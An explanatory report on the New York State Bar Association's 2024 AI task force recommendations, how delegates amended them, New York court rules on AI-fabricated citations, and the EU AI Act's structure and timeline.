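# The New York State Bar Association's 2024 recommendations on AI legislation and regulation

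## The task force, its four recommendations and the text that was adopted

On 6 April 2024 the House of Delegates, the governing body of the New York State Bar Association (NYSBA), a voluntary association of lawyers, approved a report on artificial intelligence (AI) that a task force had spent most of a year preparing. The 85-page report covers the technology, its benefits and risks, and its effects on legal practice, and it makes four recommendations on how lawyers should use AI and how governments should regulate it. The delegates reworded two of the four before they voted. The change concerns whether the association wants new laws on AI, and some of the commentary on the report still gives the earlier wording.

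Membership in the New York State Bar Association (NYSBA) is voluntary, and its policies are not legally binding. Lawyers who join pay dues, which account for $8.8 million of the $21.0 million in revenue that the association budgeted for 2024, according to its *House of Delegates Materials* (2024), the packet that delegates received before the meeting. A proposal becomes association policy when the House approves it, and the association can then use it to advise courts and lobby legislators. At the same April meeting, the delegates approved a draft bill on who may administer small estates, but only the state Legislature can enact it. Similarly, the courts issue New York's Rules of Professional Conduct, the binding ethics rules for the state's lawyers. The association's announcement of the AI vote, *New York State Bar Association Warns That AI Must Not Compromise Attorney-Client* (Alexander,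 2024), therefore listed changes to the Rules as something for the Appellate Division of the state courts to consider.

Richard Lewis, then NYSBA's president, created the task force in June 2023. That month, a federal court in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty in *Mata v. Avianca*, where lawyers had filed judicial opinions that ChatGPT had made up and then stood by them. Alexander (2023), in *New York State Bar Association Task Force To Address Emerging Policy Challenges*, gave two reasons for forming the task force, fabricated research of this kind and AI's potential to streamline daily business. Vivian Wesson, general counsel of the Presbyterian Church's Board of Pensions, chaired the task force. By April 2024 it had sixteen members, including a sitting state judge, two law school deans, scholars of legal ethics and a senior counsel at the World Bank Group.

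The association's Executive Committee approved the task force's mission statement on 10 July 2023, after a motion to postpone failed. The New York State Bar Association's *Minutes of Executive Committee Meeting* (2023) give the text. Most of it concerns the legal profession. The task force was to examine AI's impact on lawyers and courts, and its effects on privacy and access to justice. But the last sentence is a broader instruction to "suggest legislation to govern effective and responsible AI use". At the time, Lewis also spoke of evaluating how tightly AI needed to be regulated.

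### The four recommendations

The task force submitted its report in a draft dated 2 April 2024. On the cover the New York State Bar Association (2024) put a notice that the views inside were the task force's alone "unless and until adopted by the House of Delegates". In plain words, the draft's four recommendations were these:

1. NYSBA should adopt the guidelines on lawyers' use of AI that the task force had written, and should give a standing section or committee the job of updating them.
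2. NYSBA should put education ahead of legislation. Judges, lawyers, law students and regulators should learn enough about the technology to apply existing law to it.
3. Legislatures should identify risks that existing law does not address, which would probably take extensive hearings and studies with AI experts.
4. The rapid advance of AI is a reason to examine what law is for as a tool of governance. The task force named three functions: to express a society's values, to protect those values against risks, and to keep society stable and the law predictable.

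NYSBA could carry out only the first recommendation entirely on its own. The second needed the cooperation of courts and agencies, and the third was advice to legislatures. The fourth was addressed to nobody in particular and contained the task force's general advice on regulation, which was to focus on what AI does to people rather than on its technical workings, match the strictness of rules to the risk, decide between one broad law and separate rules for each industry, and cooperate across borders.

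The task force did not propose a statute, which is notable given its mission statement. It summarized many legal measures in an appendix, including the European Union's AI Act, a New York City law on hiring software, President Biden's 2023 executive order and a series of bills by New York State Assembly member Clyde Vanel, whom the members thanked for giving them his time. They nevertheless wrote that "we do not endorse any specific pending legislation". The specific textual changes they recommended were to the Rules of Professional Conduct. They proposed mentioning AI in the preamble and expanding a comment on what technological competence requires of a lawyer.

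### What the House of Delegates changed

The draft's preference for education had support before the meeting. On 28 March, the executive committee of NYSBA's Trusts and Estates Law Section sent the delegates a memorandum that "strongly endorses" the second recommendation, and NYSBA included a copy of the memorandum in the delegates' packet. Lewis (2024) took the same position in *Tackling Today's Volatile Issues*, a president's column of 1 April. Lewis argued that court rules already address the problems that AI presents in more sophisticated form, so "rather than create new laws" the profession should work out which existing protections to emphasize.

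The task force revised the report in the days before the vote, making several of the changes in response to comments from NYSBA's sections. For example, after the trusts and estates lawyers objected to any hint that an AI tool might be a person, the task force deleted "technically" from a statement that such tools are "technically not a 'person'". It did not change the contrast between education and legislation.

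The House of Delegates amended the report before approving it. The New York State Bar Association's *Minutes of House of Delegates Meeting* (2024) list about 175 people as present. After Wesson presented the report, someone offered a change to recommendation 2 as a friendly amendment, which the proposers of a motion can accept without a vote. It was refused. A formal motion to amend then passed with three abstentions, and a second motion, to qualify the text inserted by the first, passed with one. The proposers accepted a friendly amendment to recommendation 3. The House then approved the report as amended, with one abstention.

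| Passage | Draft text | Adopted text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation 2, executive summary | "prioritize education over legislation" | "prioritize education in addition to legislation" |
| Recommendation 2, full explanation | "Rather than invent new laws to address AI concerns", create an education plan | "In addition to legislation, if and when determined to be necessary", create an education plan |
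| Recommendation 3, executive summary | "Legislatures" should identify risks that existing laws do not address | "Legislatures and regulators" should identify them, "and as needed adopt regulations and legislation to address those risks" |
| Recommendation 3, full explanation | "new laws may be crafted with a focus on new categories of problems" | "new laws and regulations should be crafted to address those risks" |

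For recommendation 2, the minutes run deleted and inserted words together ("education over in addition to legislation"), so readers need the draft to tell them apart. "Over" and "Rather than invent new laws" both appear in the draft, so they are almost certainly the deleted words. The second motion also starts from the sentence as amended by the first, which no longer includes the phrase about inventing new laws.

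The new wording of recommendation 2 is clumsy, because it is hard to "prioritize" one thing "in addition to" another. The most natural reading is that NYSBA should prioritize both education and legislation. The second motion partly weakened this by making legislation conditional on a finding that it is necessary, without naming who would decide. That condition was added only to the full explanation, so the executive summary supports legislation more firmly than the explanation does. The delegates also kept the task force's main argument, that many AI risks are more sophisticated versions of problems that existing rules already cover. The adopted text therefore still leans towards existing law, but it no longer ranks education above legislation or offers education as a substitute for new laws.

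The change to recommendation 3 was less contested but is arguably the larger of the two. In the draft, legislatures were to look for gaps, and new laws "may" follow. In the adopted text, new laws and regulations "should" fill any gaps found. The addition of regulators also matters, because agencies can often write rules without a new statute. The words "as needed" in the summary soften this position a little.

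It is hard to know how contested any of this was, because the minutes give abstentions but no count of votes for and against. They also do not name the delegates who proposed the changes or give their arguments. The refusal of the first friendly amendment suggests that the report's proposers preferred their own wording, but does not show how strongly. The minutes were on the House's agenda for approval on 8 June (New York State Bar Association, *Meeting of the House of Delegates*, 2024).

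Early coverage outside the association largely missed the amendments. Gatto's *NY State Bar Association Joins Florida and California on AI Ethics Guidance*, published in the National Law Review on 8 April 2024, two days after the vote, reproduced all four recommendations in the draft wording, including "prioritize education over legislation", and linked to the draft. *AI Etiquette* (2024), a legal blog post from the same month, dated the report's release to 2 April and presented its recommendations as proposals for NYSBA to adopt. Neither misquoted the task force's report, but a reader would be wrong to take the draft wording for NYSBA's policy.

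Other accounts fit the adopted text better. In the association's announcement of 8 April, Alexander wrote that legislation "may become necessary", which is close to the second motion and very different from "rather than invent new laws". Foley Mansfield's client alert of 1 May, *Artificial Intelligence Continues to Transform the Globe in a Manner Not Seen* (2024), described "legislatures and regulators" as looking for unaddressed risks, a pairing that the delegates had added to the third recommendation.

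### The guidelines and the standing committee

The first recommendation, to adopt guidelines for lawyers, passed without amendment and was the part that made the news. Reuters, as quoted in *NY State Bar Report on AI* (2024), reported the vote as the adoption of those guidelines. The recommendation had drawn one objection beforehand, from the trusts and estates lawyers. They worried that frequent updates would make the guidelines hard to follow, and thought a reasoned reading of the existing Rules would be enough for most practitioners. They wrote that "less might be more", though they found the proposed guidance generally helpful.

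The 2024 guidelines are a four-page chart that applies fifteen of the Rules of Professional Conduct, from competence to the solicitation of clients, to AI tools. Under the rule on confidentiality, a lawyer who has a client's consent to enter confidential information into a tool should still obtain the provider's assurance that it will protect that information and keep it separate from other clients' information. Under the rule on fees, a tool that makes the work much faster may affect whether the fee is reasonable. On 31 October 2026, the House approved replacement guidelines, the New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They fill 96 pages with commentary and cover matters missing from the 2024 chart, such as AI systems with authority to act on a lawyer's behalf and software that records and summarizes conversations. They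 are also more direct about billing. According to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*, lawyers should not bill clients for time that AI saved or for time spent learning a new AI tool. Katz (2026), in *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers*, reports that the association's stated aims include keeping legal decisions in human hands and reducing bias in legal proceedings.

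NYSBA also set up the Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies, the standing body the task force had asked for. Its work goes beyond maintaining guidelines and is divided into five workstreams: access to justice, education and training, laws and regulations, AI systems for lawyers' own use, and ethics. The laws and regulations workstream examines existing law that bears on AI and comments on proposed legislation. This gives the association a regular way to take positions on particular bills, which the task force declined to do in 2024.

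Much of the task force's membership carries over to the committee. Wesson chairs the committee, and Ignatius Grande, another task force member, chairs its workstream on laws and regulations, which also includes former task force members Jonathan Armstrong and Dessislav Dobrev. The 2026 guidelines came from the ethics workstream and make three narrow recommendations, which are to adopt the updated guidelines, approve periodic updates, and coordinate with existing professional guidance. The 2026 vote therefore appears to have left the amended April 2024 wording on education, legislation and unaddressed risks unchanged.

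## Education, existing law and the risks that existing law misses

Recommendations 2 and 3 are easiest to follow as two branches of one procedure, although the task force did not present them that way. If a risk from AI is a version of a problem that the law already covers, judges, lawyers and regulators should learn enough about the technology to apply that law. If not, legislatures should hold hearings, hear from AI experts and then legislate. The House of Delegates strengthened that last step, so under the adopted text new laws and regulations "should" follow once someone has found such a risk.

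The New York State Bar Association's task force expected existing law to cover many of the risks, because it saw them as more sophisticated versions of old problems. Its report also argued that some risks shrink once users understand what a system does with data, and that applying existing law would let the law develop "in a fact-based way" as the technology changed. The task force proposed teaching through continuing education courses, bar opinions, best-practice guides and the comments that accompany the Rules of Professional Conduct.

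### Client confidentiality and the "closed system"

The task force's own example was client confidentiality. Rule 1.6 prohibits lawyers from knowingly revealing a client's confidential information and requires reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorized access to it. A lawyer who pastes a client's letter into a public chatbot may break that rule, because the provider may train its model on the text or let outside contractors read it. The task force's solution was a "closed system", which it described as one that takes anonymous queries and keeps them out of the training data. On this account, the existing duty makes a new law unnecessary, and lawyers only need to know enough to choose the right tool.

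Keeping text out of training data prevents only one kind of leak, because a provider can still store the text and an intruder can steal it. The task force quoted a warning that hackers who broke into OpenAI could obtain a law firm's searches, and with them the arguments it was considering. Its guidelines therefore say that lawyers should not only use a closed system but also check periodically whether the provider has changed anything that might compromise the information.

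Lawyers also define "closed" differently. The NY Daily Record (2024) reported that the New York City Bar Association's ethics committee used the term for systems built on a firm's "own protected databases", unlike tools such as ChatGPT that share what users type with third parties. A chatbot whose provider promises not to train on queries but keeps them on its own servers could meet the task force's description of a closed system but not the City Bar's.

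The state courts have since faced the same choice and did not leave it to individual users. In the New York State Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025), an advisory committee on AI described a pilot test of Microsoft Copilot Chat with more than 200 judges and employees. Copilot Chat does not learn from what users enter, and the committee saw "virtually no risk" of its leaking information to the public. The courts' technology staff also examined the AI versions of two standard legal databases. The LexisNexis product met the state's security standards, but the Westlaw product failed them because it ran outside a secure government cloud network. A lawyer with a sound general education in AI would have trouble discovering that alone, and a small firm has no technology division to ask. The existing duty of confidentiality seems adequate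 here, but a lawyer who knows the duty and roughly how chatbots work may still not know enough to fulfill it.

### The proposed changes to the Preamble and Comment 8

The task force proposed adding "artificial intelligence" to the Preamble, in a general statement about the importance of competence with technology. It also proposed expanding Comment 8 to Rule 1.1, the rule on competence, which already advises lawyers to keep up with the benefits and risks of technology they use to serve clients. The longer comment would oblige lawyers to:

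- keep abreast of, and be able to identify, generally available technology, including AI, that could improve representation;
- determine whether AI will in fact improve the service to a specific client;
- gain a basic understanding of how AI tools produce their results.

The duty to keep up with available technology would be the largest change. The existing comment concerns technology that "the lawyer uses", so it largely does not apply to a lawyer who avoids AI. Under the proposal, that lawyer would still have to know what the tools could do for clients. The task force opened its discussion of competence with a quotation suggesting that refusing to use more accurate and efficient technology might amount to refusing competent representation.

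It is unclear whether either amendment took effect. Neither was among the recommendations when the New York State Bar Association replaced its AI guidelines in October 2026.

According to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*, a New York City Bar committee has since asked for a national framework for AI in the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, the American Bar Association's template for state rules. That would still be professional regulation rather than legislation, but the committee evidently thinks explaining the present rules is not enough.

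### The Italian precedent

The task force wrote that other jurisdictions had already adopted its approach "effectively". Its one example was Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, which had used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's general privacy law, to restrict or modify ChatGPT and the companion chatbot Replika. The GDPR counts as existing law here because the EU had not written it for chatbots.

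In February 2023 the Garante ordered Replika's developer, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, largely because of risks to children. At the end of March it issued a similar order against OpenAI, saying the company had no legal basis for training on people's data and no way of checking users' ages. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it about a month later, with fuller privacy notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. The task force's only citation for both orders is a law firm's client alert of 7 February 2023, which predates the ChatGPT order and so can support only the Replika part of its claim.

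The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million much later, in December 2024, and Luka €5 million in 2025. A court in Rome reportedly annulled the OpenAI fine in March 2026.

The 2023 orders support the task force on one point, because they show that a regulator can apply a general law to a new technology within weeks and get a company to change its product. The rest of the record supports the task force less. If the annulment stands, even a specialist regulator applying a law it knows well will have failed to secure its largest AI penalty, although OpenAI had already changed ChatGPT.

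A bigger problem is that the example has little to do with education. The Garante succeeded because it had a broad statute, expert staff and the power to stop a company from processing data, not because it taught judges and lawyers about AI. In April 2024, neither New York nor the United States had a comprehensive privacy statute of that kind, so a well-educated New York regulator would have had less law to apply. One could fairly read the Italian case as an argument for passing a general law before the next technology arrives. The EU did not think the GDPR was sufficient, since it went on to write the AI Act.

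### Invented citations as a test of education

Invented case citations are a better test, because existing law clearly forbids them. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the judge found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith under the federal rule on court filings. He imposed the $5,000 penalty and ordered them to inform their client and the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. He did not need an AI statute to do this. It is still unclear whether teaching lawyers about the problem prevents it.

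Courts still receive filings that contain AI-fabricated material. A public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded more than 500 court decisions worldwide involving such material by the end of 2025. That December, two and a half years after *Mata*, the New York courts' advisory committee wrote that reports of such filings "remain surprisingly persistent".

The New York State Unified Court System's *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (10 October 2025) announced an interim policy on AI use in the courts. The policy requires initial and continuing AI training for all judges and for all other employees with computer access. They may use only approved generative AI programs and must check the output.

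The advisory committee first considered whether to propose any rule for lawyers and parties. State court rules already allow sanctions for false factual statements and frivolous arguments, and anyone who signs a court paper certifies that it contains neither. Bloomberg Law's *NY Court System Proposes Permissive AI Policy for Attorneys* (2026) quoted the committee's view that this implicit certification is a better defense against hallucinations than a ban or a disclosure requirement. But the committee also worried that if it did nothing, individual judges would write inconsistent rules, as had happened in the federal courts. One of its subcommittees had found in a nationwide study that some judges banned AI, others required disclosure or a special certification, and others only warned of the risks.

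The result was Part 161 of the court rules, which the chief administrative judge signed in March 2026 and which took effect on 1 June. Under the New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026), court policy is that judges should neither prohibit the use of AI in preparing papers nor require lawyers to disclose it. Judges who want a rule of their own can adopt a model rule. The model rule calls for anyone who uses an AI tool to understand "that tool's capabilities and limitations", which is close to the basic understanding the task force wanted in Comment 8. It also requires users to check independently that a paper contains no fabricated material, and their signature certifies that they did.

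The committee's proposal covered generative AI, while the final text of Part 161 covers AI in general. In 2024 the task force criticized some federal judges' orders for using the broader term, because it could force lawyers to disclose routine software for sorting documents. The broader term does much less harm in Part 161, which doesn't require disclosure.

On 26 October 2026 the advisory committee followed with a guide for attorneys. 何 (2026) reported from Taiwan, in *紐約州法院祭AI指引 律師提交文件須防「幻覺」*, that the guide advises lawyers to check every fact, quotation and claim supplied by AI against an authoritative database such as Westlaw or LexisNexis, and to keep a written record of the checks. The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026) also describes the guide as recommending verification and documentation but not disclosure. However, the databases now have AI features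 too. The advisory committee cited a 2024 Stanford University study in which the LexisNexis tool hallucinated in 17% of its answers and the Westlaw tool in 33%. Those tools may have improved since, but looking up a case is still safer than asking a second AI tool whether it exists.

These measures largely support the task force's claim about existing law. The New York State Bar Association's *AI and the Courts* notes that the interim policy and Part 161 mostly reflect duties that judges and lawyers already had, though it adds that questions remain about enforcement. The measures give less support to the draft's ranking of education above lawmaking, because in practice the courts have used rules to educate. The courts made training compulsory, and the advisory committee defended the model rule partly as a way to make people aware that AI programs fabricate material.

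State Senator Michelle Hinchey now wants a statute as well, aimed at judges. Wang's *NY Court System Issues Rules for AI Use by Judges, Staff* (October 2025) reported that US Senator Chuck Grassley had written to two federal judges who had issued orders with made-up citations. Hinchey's bill, S.10741, cites this episode and is meant to act before anything similar happens in New York, according to the Post Journal's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026). Under the bill, a judge who knowingly or recklessly relied on fabricated legal authority in a judicial writing would commit misconduct. Despite the headline, using AI would not be misconduct in itself, and the bill excuses good-faith interpretation and immaterial errors that a judge can quickly correct. In deciding a case, the state's Commission on Judicial Conduct would have to consider what training or verification procedures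 applied, so the bill treats education as relevant to blame but not as a replacement for a rule.

The number of fabricated citations shows that publicity and professional warnings have not been enough, but it doesn't show that education fails, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers now prepare with AI. If those filings increased tenfold while cases of fabrication increased fivefold, the rate of fabrication would have halved. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for fake citations, which raises the count even if lawyers are no more careless than before. Better tools may lower the count even if education has had no effect.

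The count also includes many filings by people without lawyers, who do not take continuing education courses and may not know the rules. The advisory committee found that courts usually let such litigants off with a warning, though a Missouri court dismissed one litigant's appeal and imposed a $10,000 sanction. NYSBA's plan to educate judges, lawyers, law students and regulators would not reach these litigants. The courts are considering videos and written guidance for them instead. Ignorance was also not the only problem in *Mata*, where the lawyers stood by the fake opinions after the court had questioned them. A proper test of training would compare the rate of fabrications per AI-assisted filing among lawyers with and without it.

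### The gaps the task force had already found

The second branch begins with a search for risks that existing law does not address, but the report's chapter on risks already contains several candidates. The task force wrote that the law "struggles" to decide who is liable when AI causes harm. Courts were grappling with the use of copyrighted works in training, the ownership of AI output and patents on AI inventions. Enforcement across borders would be difficult because most technology companies offer their systems worldwide. The task force also wrote that AI operating beyond human understanding and control had "surfaced more as a probable fact" than as science fiction, although it cited a general explainer from the California Institute of Technology. It concluded that current laws and regulations "have failed to keep pace with AI development".

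That is in some tension with the draft's advice to educate people "rather than invent new laws", because teaching people to apply the law will not always help if the law has fallen behind.

The task force said that many of AI's risks are old problems, and recommendation 3 is meant to address the rest. The law can also fall behind because courts have not yet worked out how to apply an existing general principle to AI. The task force listed several grounds on which people could already sue over AI, including discrimination, defamation, copyright infringement and breach of privacy. On proposals for new rules on AI-generated evidence, it similarly said that legislation takes time and that trial judges could develop workable answers in the meantime, as they had with evidence from social media.

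This reply is fairly convincing for copyright and much of liability, where people bring cases and judges can learn from them. It is weak for loss of control, because courts mostly act after harm has occurred and someone has sued, and by then the harm might be irreversible. Better-educated judges would not change that. The reply is also weak for companies outside a court's reach, and the task force itself expected local, state and federal regulation to fall short without international cooperation.

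The procedure also has no obvious place for an old problem that existing law covers badly, such as doubtful scientific evidence. New York courts admit expert testimony based on a new scientific technique only if the relevant scientific community generally accepts it, a test known as *Frye*. Judges know the test well, but the New York State Unified Court System reported in 2025 that some people question whether general acceptance is a useful standard for technology that changes so quickly, and that the advisory committee may consider recommending a modified test. Asking only whether a risk is new would wrongly send this one to the education branch, so it is more useful to ask whether the existing rule works.

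The adopted text, recorded as amended in the New York State Bar Association minutes, does not assign this work to anyone. It names no agency or legislative committee and sets no deadline. The delegates kept the warning that the search might mean "increased costs" but did not say who would pay them.

In November 2023 Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed A.4969, a bill first proposed by Assembly member Clyde Vanel to create a state commission to study AI. That commission might have carried out the studies the task force recommended. The task force mentioned the veto in its appendix, but in recommending studies it neither asked the governor to reconsider nor suggested an alternative. The legislature could still have held hearings through its ordinary committees. The courts' advisory committee, which Judge Zayas established in 2024, has a more definite assignment than the one the task force proposed.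 Its more than 40 members include legislators, it reports annually, and its mandate includes recommending legislation, though only on AI in the courts.

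## What law is for, how strictly to regulate, and the EU AI Act

When a legislature finds a risk that existing law doesn't cover, it still has to decide what kind of law to write. The task force advises on that decision in Recommendation 4, and the New York State Bar Association minutes record no change to the recommendation. The advice is abstract and is easiest to understand when applied to the European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI that the task force summarized in an appendix.

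### Three functions of law

The New York State Bar Association's *NYSBA Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Report and Recommendations* (2024) lists three functions of law in governing AI. One is to express a society's values and reinforce its basic principles. For example, the EU AI Act bans social scoring, the rating of people on their social behavior or personal characteristics. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *Prohibited practices* that the Act bans practices that "inherently violate fundamental rights and Union values". A more accurate scoring system would still be illegal, because the objection is to the scoring itself.

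Law also protects those values against risks. The Act allows employers to use recruitment software, but because such software can repeat past discrimination, developers will have to design it so that people can oversee it effectively.

The remaining function of law is to stabilize society and make legal rules more certain. Some member states were already exploring their own AI rules when the EU was drafting the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The Act gives this as a reason for a single law, since a company selling the same software in several countries would otherwise face several sets of rules.

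The list is useful for asking what a bill's sponsors want from it. For instance, a ban can express a value even if nobody enforces it, while protection depends heavily on enforcement. But the task force did not rank the functions or discuss what to do when they conflict.

### Effects, strictness, scope and borders

The rest of recommendation 4 lists four considerations for anyone writing AI rules. The task force suggested focusing on AI's effects on individuals and society instead of technical features such as algorithms or databases, because AI can do both good and harm. For example, the same image generator can produce an advertisement or a fake nude picture of a classmate, and a rule about its algorithm would restrict both or neither.

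A ban on AI-generated sexual deepfakes, which the EU added to the Act in 2026, follows this advice closely. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) still lets developers build systems that can generate and alter images. They may not release a system intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly makes such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. Although the ban focuses on effects, regulators still need to understand how the systems work to enforce it, because the possible safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse requests and filtering its output.

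The task force described a spectrum of strictness that runs from detailed legal regulation, through principles, to self-regulation. For AI-generated video, a detailed rule might specify the label each video must carry, while a principle might forbid deceiving viewers and leave courts to work out the rest. Under self-regulation, the video companies would write their own code of conduct. The task force supported matching the strictness of rules to risk, but named no AI system that governments should ban or license. Its appendix describes the EU's bans and a New York bill to license high-risk systems, but recommends neither.

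Lawmakers also have to choose between one comprehensive law and separate rules for each sector or industry. The task force did not pick one, and allowed for a mix. The EU's AI Act is a comprehensive law whose rules apply across sectors, but the EU has also moved towards a mix. Under a 2026 amendment that takes a "sectoral approach" to machinery, most AI requirements for machines will come through the EU's existing machinery regulation. For some other products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, the Commission can limit the Act's requirements where the product's own law gives equivalent protection. A single law is less likely to leave gaps between industries, but manufacturers that already have a safety regulator may have to prove the same thing twice.

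Finally, the task force expected American rules to fall short without international cooperation. Data can cross borders, developers can write algorithms anywhere and export them, and a system's output can affect people in a country where neither the developer nor the computers are located. A local regulator's one advantage is that it probably gains power by keeping data in its territory.

A large market can get some of the benefit of international cooperation without other countries' agreement. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers companies that place AI systems on the EU market, wherever those companies are established. The task force noted that the Act also applies to companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output in the EU, and it expected a significant effect on American organizations. It pointed out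 that US-owned organizations had received most fines under the EU's privacy law. New York could similarly regulate employers that hire in the state, but it would probably have more trouble than the EU making a foreign developer redesign a product.

### An AI tool that screens job applicants

The task force gave four factors for deciding how strict AI rules should be: the sector, the importance of the social activity, the rights affected and the risks.

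The software's sector is not obvious. The task force's examples were law enforcement and health care, so the software might count as health care even when it is screening accountants, or it might count as employment. The importance of the activity is much clearer and favors stricter rules, because "hiring applicants" is one of the task force's examples.

The task force gave due process and privacy as examples of rights. Applicants have an interest in keeping their personal data private. Due process mainly restrains governments, so it would matter more if the hospital were public. The most important right here is probably freedom from discrimination, which the task force did not list. The European Commission's *Employment* warns that AI used in recruitment may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination, and gives this as a reason for treating such AI as high-risk.

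Job loss and misinformation, the task force's examples of risks, do not fit the hospital's software very well. The main danger is that a flawed tool rejects the same kinds of qualified people at every employer that uses it. How serious this is depends on what data the developer used, how often the tool makes mistakes and whether anyone reviews the rejections.

The four factors make pure self-regulation hard to defend for this software, but they leave the form of regulation largely open. New York City and the EU have both legislated on hiring tools, in very different ways. The city requires employers to have a third party audit their tools for bias every year and to publish the results, with fines of $500 to $1,500 per instance. The EU will require a conformity assessment (a check that the system meets the Act's requirements), along with controls on data quality, registration, human oversight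 and incident reporting. Most of the EU's duties fall on the developer rather than the employer. Both approaches are consistent with the four factors, which are unweighted and give no guidance on who should bear a duty.

The factors also leave open how much it matters that a manager makes the final choice. The city's law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's judgment. Similarly, McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement alone does not take a tool out of the high-risk class. A tool may be exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The Commission rejects that exception for a job-matching system because the system's recommendations directly affect which candidates reach employers. The hospital's software would almost certainly be high-risk for the same reason.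 According to Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*, the Act may apply directly to an American company that uses a recruitment tool to assess candidates based in the EU, so a hospital recruiting nurses from Ireland would need to check whether it is covered.

### The task force's summary of the AI Act

The task force described the Act as a risk-based law that bans some uses of AI, strictly regulates others and relies on self-regulation where the risk is low. Besides social scoring, its list of banned uses included:

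- sorting people biometrically by sensitive characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation;
- collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases;
- recognizing emotions in workplaces and schools;
- manipulating people to circumvent their free will, or exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability.

High-risk uses include critical infrastructure, credit scoring, hiring and law enforcement, as well as AI in certain products, such as medical devices. These remain legal, but developers must assess their systems before release, monitor them afterwards and report incidents. Banks and insurers, among others, must assess the effects on fundamental rights. People affected by a high-risk system can complain and receive an explanation of decisions that affect their rights. Tighter limits apply to police use of live facial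 recognition and similar tools in public. The task force listed three permitted purposes: searching for victims of crimes such as abduction, preventing a specific terrorist threat and finding suspects in certain serious crimes.

This outline is fair, but it leaves out the transparency category. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, transparency, and minimal or none. The transparency rules require, among other things, that developers of generative AI mark synthetic audio, images, video and text. The task force also wrote that AI poses "unacceptable" risk in areas such as health care, education and public services. The Act uses that label for banned practices, while most of the uses it regulates in those areas are high-risk and legal.

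### Does the compute threshold regulate technology instead of effects?

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, are hard to classify by use because their developers cannot foresee everything people will do with them. The Act therefore regulates these models separately. The task force explained that developers must provide technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish summaries of the training content.

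Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission defines as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or from others with an equivalent impact. Developers must evaluate these models, test them by trying to provoke failures, reduce the risks they find, keep the models secure, and report serious incidents and energy efficiency. The task force mentioned a computing-power threshold for these duties but did not give the figure. *Article 51* of the EU AI Act sets it at more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs in training.

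A compute threshold looks like the kind of rule the task force advised against. Training compute describes how a developer built a model, and it is the same whether people use the model to design medicines or to defraud pensioners. A fixed threshold would also miss a growing number of capable models as training methods improve and developers get the same capabilities from less computation. The EU anticipated this and made the Commission responsible for adjusting the threshold.

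However, exceeding the threshold only creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, the Act's own explanation of the rule, calls compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". A developer can contest the presumption with evidence of what its model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on factors such as its number of users, autonomy and access to tools. Some technical test may be unavoidable if safety duties are to begin early, because regulators cannot observe a model's effects before its release, whereas its developer can calculate the training compute.

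The Act's defenders have the better argument about its duties, which mostly aim to prevent harm. Their argument about the trigger is weaker, because a model's capabilities are a property of the technology, even if they are closer to its effects than compute is. But the task force said only that regulators "should consider" focusing on effects, which leaves room for a technical threshold as a first screen. The threshold is best seen as an exception that general-purpose models make necessary, and it works only to the extent that compute predicts capability.

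The task force did not discuss any of this. It came closest when it remarked that the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models did not seem to distinguish between models by their use.

### The dates, and the postponement of 2026

The summary was out of date when the delegates voted on it. The task force wrote that Parliament was expected to adopt the Act, which would not come into force until at least two years after that vote. Parliament had approved the Act on 13 March 2024, more than three weeks before the delegates met, according to European Sources Online. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, approved it on 21 May. The Act entered into force on 1 August, less than five months after Parliament's vote. The minutes of the April meeting record no correction.

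The task force had probably confused entry into force with application, the date from which people must comply. The Act's general application date was 2 August 2026, more than two years after the vote, but the bans applied from 2 February 2025. A lawyer who relied on the summary could have told a client selling emotion-recognition software for offices that it had until at least March 2026 to withdraw the product, more than a year after the ban applied.

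The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the current schedule:

| Date | What starts to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy rules and the original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, and enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
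| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The last two dates come from the 2026 amendment. Before it, the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring would have started on 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on the amendment on 16 June, and the Council of the European Union adopted the amendment on 29 June (*Voting result*, 2026). It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the 2 August deadline. The European Union said the change was needed because the technical standards companies needed were late and member states had been slow to establish the authorities that would supervise companies.

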